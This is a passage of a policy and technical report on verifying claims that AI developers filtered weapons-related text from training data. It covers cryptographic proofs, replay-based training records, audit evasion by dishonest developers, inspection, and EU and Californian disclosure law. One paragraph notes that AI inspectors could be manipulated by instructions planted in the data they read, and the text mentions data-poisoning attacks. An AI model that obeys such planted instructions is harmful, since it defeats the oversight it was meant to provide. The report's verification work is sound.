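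The proofs take a lot of computing, in large part because they need exact calculations, often on very large integers, while AI processors are fastest with low-precision numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one processor only because it works through the model one layer at a time.

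If proving cost a thousand times as much as training, a proof for gpt-oss-120b would cost about

1,000 × $8.4 million = $8.4 billion,

using the earlier estimate of its pretraining cost. The factor comes from fine-tuning, so the true figure for pretraining could be quite different, but no plausible correction makes it a routine expense.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They focus on the amount of computing used in training, which many rules for advanced AI use as a threshold and which regulators now learn only from the companies. Liu and Sharma describe the work as a formal sketch of certification with dedicated hardware. By that description, the paper argues that engineers could build such a system, but only a demonstration on a large model would change the cost estimate above. Proof of how much computing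 a developer used also would not show which documents the developer trained on.

A proof takes less computation if it doesn't cover the training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. For a 512-token text, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion.

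Nobody needs this kind of proof for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run the test directly. But it could help with the unfiltered twin, which a developer may not want to publish because it has the hazardous knowledge. The developer could commit to the twin's weights and prove its score on questions the auditor picks, so outsiders could measure the filter's effect without access to the twin. They would still have to trust the developer that the two models were trained identically except for the filter.

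### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, costs much less but has a small chance of missing a cheat. During training, a program run by the developer adds an entry to a signed record at every update of the weights. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data used in the update, and of the weights and the internal state of the optimiser (the part of the training program that calculates the changes) before and after it. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.

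Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the recording program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a narrow fixed matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and hashes the much smaller product θQ. A developer could try to change the weights without changing the product. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change can't be confined to a few weights, which makes it easier to catch in other ways. They also attacked their own scheme by optimising a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen texts while keeping the product the same, but every altered model they report failed the check.

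The fingerprints show that each update starts where the last one ended. To check that updates used the declared data, the recording program replays about 1% of them. It restores the earlier weights, runs the declared update on the declared data and compares the result with the recorded one. The program uses a hash of the record to decide whether to replay an update. The record already includes the update's outcome, so the developer can't behave honestly only when it expects a check. The system counts an aborted run as a failure, which stops a developer from restarting until the checks happen to miss any dishonest updates.

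If a developer cheats on k updates and the program replays each with probability p, the chance that no replay falls on a dishonest update is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1%, this is 37% for 100 dishonest updates, 5% for 300 and 1% for about 460. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, detection rates almost exactly matched their theoretical estimates. They report near-certain detection for any amount of text large enough for an effective poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts a model by planting documents in its training data.

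They spread the dishonest text evenly over the run, though, and a developer could concentrate it. Suppose a large run uses 4 million tokens in each update. The 305 million tokens with which O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models would then fit into 77 updates, and the chance of escaping every replay would be

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46.

Replaying 5% of updates would cut the developer's chance of escaping detection to about 2%, but would take more compute. A developer who spread the same text thinly across a thousand updates would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection. The right replay rate for checking a filtering claim therefore depends on the size of the updates and the smallest amount of hazardous text that would matter.

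The recording program's overhead is low by the standards of the field. In a run with 2.02 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma found that training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a real pretraining run, with training split across processors so that the program could copy data while the processors waited for each other. If the overhead were the same for gpt-oss-120b, it would add at most $1.6 million to the $8.4 million estimate, but nobody has tried the system at that size.

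### What "inclusion" and "exclusion" mean

The system supports two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the developer used a given sample in training, and an exclusion query checks that it did not. Liu and Sharma pair each query with an attack. In an inclusion attack, the developer trains on data it hasn't declared, such as questions from a test on which it will later report a score. In an exclusion attack, the developer falsely claims to have withheld a sample.

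In the experiment, however, the dishonest developer in the exclusion attack seems to declare text and then not train on it. That would matter to someone who wants to know that a model learned from a certain dataset, but the lie that matters for filtering is the reverse. A developer who secretly trains on virology papers while claiming to have removed them is adding undeclared text or substituting it for declared text. The relevant results are therefore those for addition and substitution, and detection was nearly certain for those too.

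What an outsider can check depends on how much the developer publishes. If the developer publishes the weights, the signed record and the training data, Liu and Sharma claim protection against both attacks. If it publishes only the weights and the record, they claim protection only against inclusion attacks. An outsider can then confirm that the weights belong to the record and that a particular passage is not among the data fingerprints, but can't see the rest of the data. With the weights alone, the system can't certify anything.

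The guarantee also depends on trusting some software. Part of the recording program is deliberately scrambled code that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma make what they call an engineering assumption that the developer can't forge, copy or modify this code. That may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, their first use for the system, but a company or government with much at stake would try harder to break the code's protection. A slower version of the system replaces the scrambled code with a cryptographic proof.

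The verifier also needs the initial weights, which should be random. If they come from an earlier model, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's apparently did, that model may already have learned the hazardous material, and the record of the later run won't show it. The update program must be short too, because otherwise a developer could hide training text in its code.

### Paraphrases

The data fingerprints in Training Witnesses only support exact matches. The recording program slides a window of fixed length along the tokens and computes a number for each position. For a window of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the number is

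t₁aⁿ⁻¹ + t₂aⁿ⁻² + … + tₙ (mod p),

where a is a fixed base and p a large prime. An auditor with a suspect paper computes the same numbers and looks for them in the record. If the developer changed one token, every window that contains it gives a different number. With a window of 50 tokens, a change in every fortieth token would leave nothing to match.

Rewritten versions of hazardous papers can enter the training data even if the developer isn't cheating, because ordinary synthetic data can contain them. An auditor could check for every paper in the WMDP collection, find none of them, and still not know whether the model was trained on rewritten versions.

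A public query service would also create a new hazard, because anyone could submit virology papers, see which ones were missing from the training data, and so learn part of the removal list. Accredited auditors would probably have to submit the queries on everyone else's behalf.

To find paraphrases, the auditor has to run a hazard classifier over the committed data. ZkAudit, a design that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, would allow this without revealing the data. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. The auditor then specifies a calculation, such as counting the documents that a classifier rates as hazardous, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the design on image recognition and recommendation systems, which are far smaller than current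 language models.

The costs that Xia and colleagues collected give a rough idea of what a text version would take. For the small language model GPT-2, the fastest system they list needs about 0.3 seconds per token on one server. Suppose a keyword list first narrows the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining data to the 8.42% of documents it flags, or about 42 billion tokens. Proving the classifier's results on these would take

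42 × 10⁹ × 0.3 s ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ s ≈ 400 years

on one server. One company claims a speed of 0.019 seconds per token on an H100 processor, which would reduce this to about 25 years, or three months on a hundred processors. That figure comes from a company blog post without peer review, and the systems differ so much that either estimate could be off by a large factor.

Checking a random sample would take much less work but prove less. If a classifier flags none of 100,000 randomly chosen documents, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it would flag fewer than about 3 in 100,000 documents in the corpus. A corpus of 410 million documents could pass this check and still contain about 12,000 hazardous ones, half as many as the fine-tuning collection in *Deep Ignorance* contained.

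The choice of classifier matters as much as the cryptography. An auditor who runs the developer's own filter at the same threshold will find nothing, because the developer has already removed everything that filter flags. The auditor needs a different classifier with a known error rate on rewritten text, and experts who can read a sample of what it flags.

### Audits that a developer can prepare for

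A mathematically sound proof about a model can still be misleading. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined designs that let a company prove its model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy while keeping the model secret. If a dishonest company sees the audit data before training, it can craft its training data so that a model trained honestly on it passes the audit but misbehaves elsewhere. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine recent designs they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

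Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these designs is not broken. The proofs correctly establish a fact about one dataset, but readers assume the fact holds more widely.

They did not study claims about excluded data, but such claims seem likely to have the same weakness. A developer who knows the auditor's classifier can rewrite hazardous text until the classifier no longer flags it. A developer acting in better faith may tune its filter against the public test it expects to face, as Chen and colleagues did when they chose a classifier and threshold based on the resulting scores. In either case, the audit would overstate the model's safety.

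As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose testing with data independent of both the model and its training data, and using new data for each audit. For a filtering claim, the developer would publish its commitments first, and the auditor would then choose the classifier and the knowledge questions. The parties could agree beforehand on what counts as hazardous, but the auditor has to withhold the particular test.

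### Confidential inspection

The older alternative is to let a trusted inspector examine the data. A government institute or an accredited auditor would work at the developer's premises or through a secure computer, and publish its conclusions but not the text. The inspector could read samples of the removed and remaining documents, run several classifiers, and check the synthetic text and reinforcement-learning tasks that a document filter might miss.

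Having an inspector scan the training data is far cheaper than proving cryptographically that hazardous content was left out. *Deep Ignorance* used about 2,900 processor-hours for its filtering run, or roughly $12,000 at $4 an hour. A similar scan of 10 trillion tokens would cost about $230,000 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of tokens. The inspector can check every document instead of a sample, and experts with the right clearance can judge the unclear cases.

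| Method | Can it find paraphrases? | Does it tie the data to the weights? | What the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a public corpus | Yes, with a classifier | Only if someone repeats the training | The developer's word that it used no other data |
| Membership inference | Rarely | Weakly | The choice of reference texts |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training, with a classifier | As well as the classifier can | Yes | The classifier and standard cryptography |
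| Training Witnesses | No | Yes, with a small chance of error | Scrambled code on the developer's computers |
| Confidential inspection | Yes | Only with a reliable training record | The inspector |

The weakness of inspection is that everyone else has to trust the inspector's findings. Rival companies may worry about leaks, and foreign governments may not believe another country's institute. An institute that inspected many developers would also gather an unusually complete picture of which documents are dangerous, and would have to protect that information well.

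A developer could also deceive an inspector by presenting a clean dataset that it never used, or by leaving out a training stage. Commitments published during training would make it harder to present a false dataset, and a record like the one in Training Witnesses would tie the data to the weights. Inspection and such a record work better together than either does alone, because the inspector can judge the meaning of text that the record can only match exactly.

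A trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor, could reduce the trust that inspection requires. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it can conceal the data and the program, reveal only selected results, and certify that the stated program produced them. A developer could run the auditor's classifier over its corpus this way and release only the count. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but as Xia and colleagues note, users have to trust the company that made the chip.

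An AI system could do some of the reading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes AI inspectors that work through sensitive data and output only a harmless final result, and estimates that they are one to four years from being feasible. A model capable of the work may not be trustworthy enough to do it. It would also have to resist manipulation, because the developer writes or selects the text it reads and could plant instructions there.

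*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines several of these ideas for checks between parties that don't trust each other. Devices on the data centre's network would record what the computers do and commit to the record. Inspectors would later examine random samples of it on computers with no outside connection. This is the proposal's first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. The paper is mainly about how companies use their computers, but the same records could show which data went into a training run.

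A developer has to start all of these records when training begins. It can't produce a Training Witnesses record for a finished model, and a commitment made today doesn't show what data it used last year. For gpt-oss and the many other models released without such records, an inspector would have to work from whatever data and logs the company kept, and outsiders can only test the weights.

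## What disclosure rules ask about training data

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose information about how they trained general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four obligations for providers, the companies or people who place such models on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that want to build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary is the only information about the data that a provider must make public.

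The Act doesn't cover every model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took less than a third of that. Evo 2 and the protein models generate biological sequences, so they probably fall outside the rules too.

### The public summary

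Providers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). The amount of detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

| Data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| All text | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
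| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Commercially licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which products |
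| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if on the market, and information about any others |

Small companies can list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers have to publish the summary on their website, and wherever else they distribute the model, by the time the model reaches the EU market. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027.

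The summary covers every training stage, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning, which is useful because hazardous material can enter after pretraining. The entry on synthetic data also lets a reader look up the summary of the model that generated the data. However, the template doesn't require a breakdown by stage or the proportions of different sources, so a reader can't tell whether a scientific collection was a tiny part of the pretraining data or half of the midtraining data.

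A small hazardous collection would be hard to spot in these disclosures. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If a provider used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 150 billion tokens. The longest *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.2% of that cutoff, so a general description would be enough for a collection of that size.

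*AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025), by three lawyers at the firm William Fry, describes the result as transparency in aggregate rather than precise detail. The Commission intended this. It asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law, chiefly copyright, and otherwise protects information about how providers select and process their data.

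### Questions about removed content

The EU's template for disclosing training data has two compulsory questions about what a provider left out. The first concerns copyright holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining. For the second, the provider must describe in general terms its measures to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, mainly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. The template's examples of such measures are keywords and classifiers, which developers also use to filter weapons-related text.

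Most of the text that a CBRN filter removes is legal, such as virology papers in scientific journals, even when it could help an attacker. A small exception is instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances for a terrorist offence, which the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers. A provider that removed a terrorist group's manual would have something to report under this question. The regulation exempts material published for education or research, which is what the *Deep Ignorance* filter was built to find.

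The rest of the form doesn't require providers to disclose much about filtering either. They report the size of their data after processing, so the figure doesn't show how much data they removed. A filtered version of a public dataset doesn't count as a separate dataset. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part, and some providers might mention a hazard filter there. Providers can also add other information about data processing in an optional box at the end.

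### What open-source models escape

Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two obligations, the technical documentation and the information for companies building on the model. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the public summary are still required.

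The EU AI Act exempts most open-source developers from providing the technical documentation most relevant to a filtering claim. Annex XI, which sets out the contents of that documentation, covers how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered its data. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring disclosure of a weapons filter.

Someone who undoes a filter would usually not have to disclose the training data they added. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only by using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Restoring viral knowledge to the largest filtered protein model took at most 0.4% of the original computing. If an attack on a language model needed a similar share, a team could republish the altered model without having to provide a summary of the text it had added.

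### When a model poses systemic risk

The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

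The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for such models wanted a narrower rule. They write in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed the rule would cover only 5 to 15 providers, while some estimates suggest hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor-hours for gpt-oss-120b. At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the same type of processor, this comes to

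2,100,000 × 3,600 × 0.34 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a quarter of the threshold. Any computing not included in those hours would raise the total, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. But on this estimate, the Act would not automatically class gpt-oss-120b as a systemic risk, even though OpenAI thought the model needed a worst-case test before release.

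### How the Code of Practice treats filtering

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow the code has to show compliance another way. Meta, a major publisher of open-weight models, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

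The chapter lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among its examples of safety measures, and illustrates it with data that might teach a model bad tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. This is an odd choice because *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on tendencies. But the chapter also encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly weakening a model's biomedical abilities, and it requires every signatory to assess CBRN risk.

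The chapter has stricter requirements for evidence. Given how the provider will release the model, a safety measure must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. The more a provider relies on a measure to judge the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that measure under attack. The tests must match the skill of the likely attackers and the tools that users are expected to have. A provider that relied mainly on filtering to justify publishing a model's weights would therefore need something like the fine-tuning experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, probably with a search tool as well.

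The provider must compare the model's risk with safety measures in place against its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. It can do this by removing the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without training a second version on unfiltered data. This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send their evidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, in a Model Report. It is due by the time the model reaches the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives the main justification at once. For a filtered model, the relevant contents would include:

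- a general description of the training method and data
- the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- every safety measure, with its limitations
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The requirement to state when the justification would fail suits filtering well. A provider might write that its conclusion depends on hazardous text being hard to collect, or on fine-tuning costing more than a certain amount. If someone then published a collection of such text, the provider would have to revisit the report. But it could not recall weights it had already released, so the update might only record the problem.

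The office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories also keep a detailed description of the safety measures for at least ten years, and the office can ask for it. The Act's confidentiality rules protect all of this information, including trade secrets.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. They don't have to publish a summary for a model they judge at least as safe as an earlier, accepted model. One condition for that judgement is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. This condition would be weak protection by itself, because a filter can produce low scores without making the knowledge hard to restore. Other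 conditions require signatories to rule out new risk scenarios and known differences that would materially raise the risk, and a move from a closed release to an open one should normally fail these conditions.

### Enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine for failing to publish a training summary as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or recall under these powers appears to have been made public so far.

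The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on individual works. A false statement about a particular set of papers could go unnoticed unless a whistleblower or rights holder raised it. The office also has limited staff for the technical work. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and criticised the Commission's hiring rules as too slow to recruit the people it needs.

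### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closer than the EU template to requiring developers to disclose filtering. Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. The law covers both free and paid models and has no general exemption for open-source models.

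A developer could answer only that it filtered the data for quality and safety, without saying which subjects it filtered out or how much data it removed. The law also requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points in general ranges, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. None of these answers would show how well a filter worked.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, doesn't separately require developers to disclose training data. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including risk from CBRN weapons. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. The provision most relevant to filtering may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements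 about catastrophic risk or its management. A developer doesn't have to say that it filtered its data, but a knowingly false claim that it did could break the law. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and doesn't require developers to publish their training data either.

### How much developers disclose in practice

The latest available edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

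The fall occurred partly because the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, regardless of whether the information is reassuring or independently verified. It predates the start of EU enforcement, so it can't show whether the threat of fines has made a difference. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a lot about its models and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value documentation more than ordinary chatbot users do.

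### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains an open-source model with 30 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this takes

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

well below the EU threshold for systemic risk. The developer filters biological-threat text out of the pretraining data, forgets to filter the midtraining data, and announces that it has removed hazardous material. It then files everything that EU and Californian law requires.

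These documents show that the model's training data contained more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If the developer scraped 3 million domains, the summary lists 300,000 of them, probably including several large archives of scientific papers. An archive would appear on the list whether the filter had removed a hundred of its papers or none. The Californian document adds a sentence saying that the developer filtered the data for safety. Neither document reveals the mistake in midtraining.

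The table compares this with what the AI Office would receive if the same developer had used five times as much computing power, exceeded the threshold and followed the code.

| Question from the opening section | Public documents, below the threshold | Report to the AI Office, above it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer remove the material at every stage? | They show some possible sources, but not what was removed | Probably answered, if the developer describes the filter fully |
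| Does the model lack the capability as a result? | No answer | Test results, but no required comparison with a twin |
| What does it cost to put the capability back? | No answer | Results of attacks, if the developer relies on the filter |
| Can a user supply the missing information? | No answer | Partly answered by tests with realistic tools |
| Does the tested knowledge track the ability to do harm? | No answer | The developer's case that its tests are valid |
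| Can an outsider check the claim? | Only by testing the model | The office can demand records; the public can't see them |

A reader can't fully answer any of the six questions from the public documents, which help only a little with the first. The AI Office would know much more, mainly because the code requires evidence about the finished model. It would still depend on the developer's account of the data unless it asked for the underlying records or the developer had kept a verifiable account.

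### The case for and against fuller disclosure

Developers can reasonably want to keep some details of their training data secret. They compete partly through how they choose and mix data, which is one of their main ways of competing, and a rival could easily copy a good mixture. xAI made a version of this argument in December 2025 when it sued to block AB 2013, claiming that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and compel it to speak. Disclosure also invites lawsuits. The EU summary is meant to help copyright holders find out who used their work, so describing its data precisely makes a developer easier to sue.

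The danger of publishing a removal list is a stronger objection for weapons-related text. Details of the classifier could also help someone disguise hazardous text so that it passes the filter, and attackers can learn from a published recovery cost how little they need to spend.

These objections are much weaker against summary figures about the filter. The share of documents removed at each stage, the filter's error rate on real text, the scores of a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, and the length of the fine-tuning tests reveal neither the data mixture nor the hazardous documents. They also give copyright holders little to use in court. O'Brien and colleagues published figures of this kind for *Deep Ignorance* while withholding the removed text. Reporting that a little fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge might encourage some attackers, but competent ones can test this themselves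 once they have the weights, whereas a company or regulator relying on the filter may never run the test.

Fuller disclosure would also give developers less to gain from vague claims. At present, a developer that ran a crude keyword search can publish the same sentence as one that spent months testing its filter, and most readers can't tell them apart. If developers published comparable figures, expert readers could reward the better work. The cost would fall hardest on small developers, who may be unable to afford to train an unfiltered twin model, so a fair rule would probably let them state that they hadn't trained one.

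A developer could put all of these figures in the optional box of the EU template today. The Commission may not be able to make them compulsory for every provider, because Article 53 requires a summary of the content "used for training", and the provider didn't use the text that the filter removed. But the Commission already asks about the removal of illegal content under the same article, so it evidently reads those words with some flexibility.
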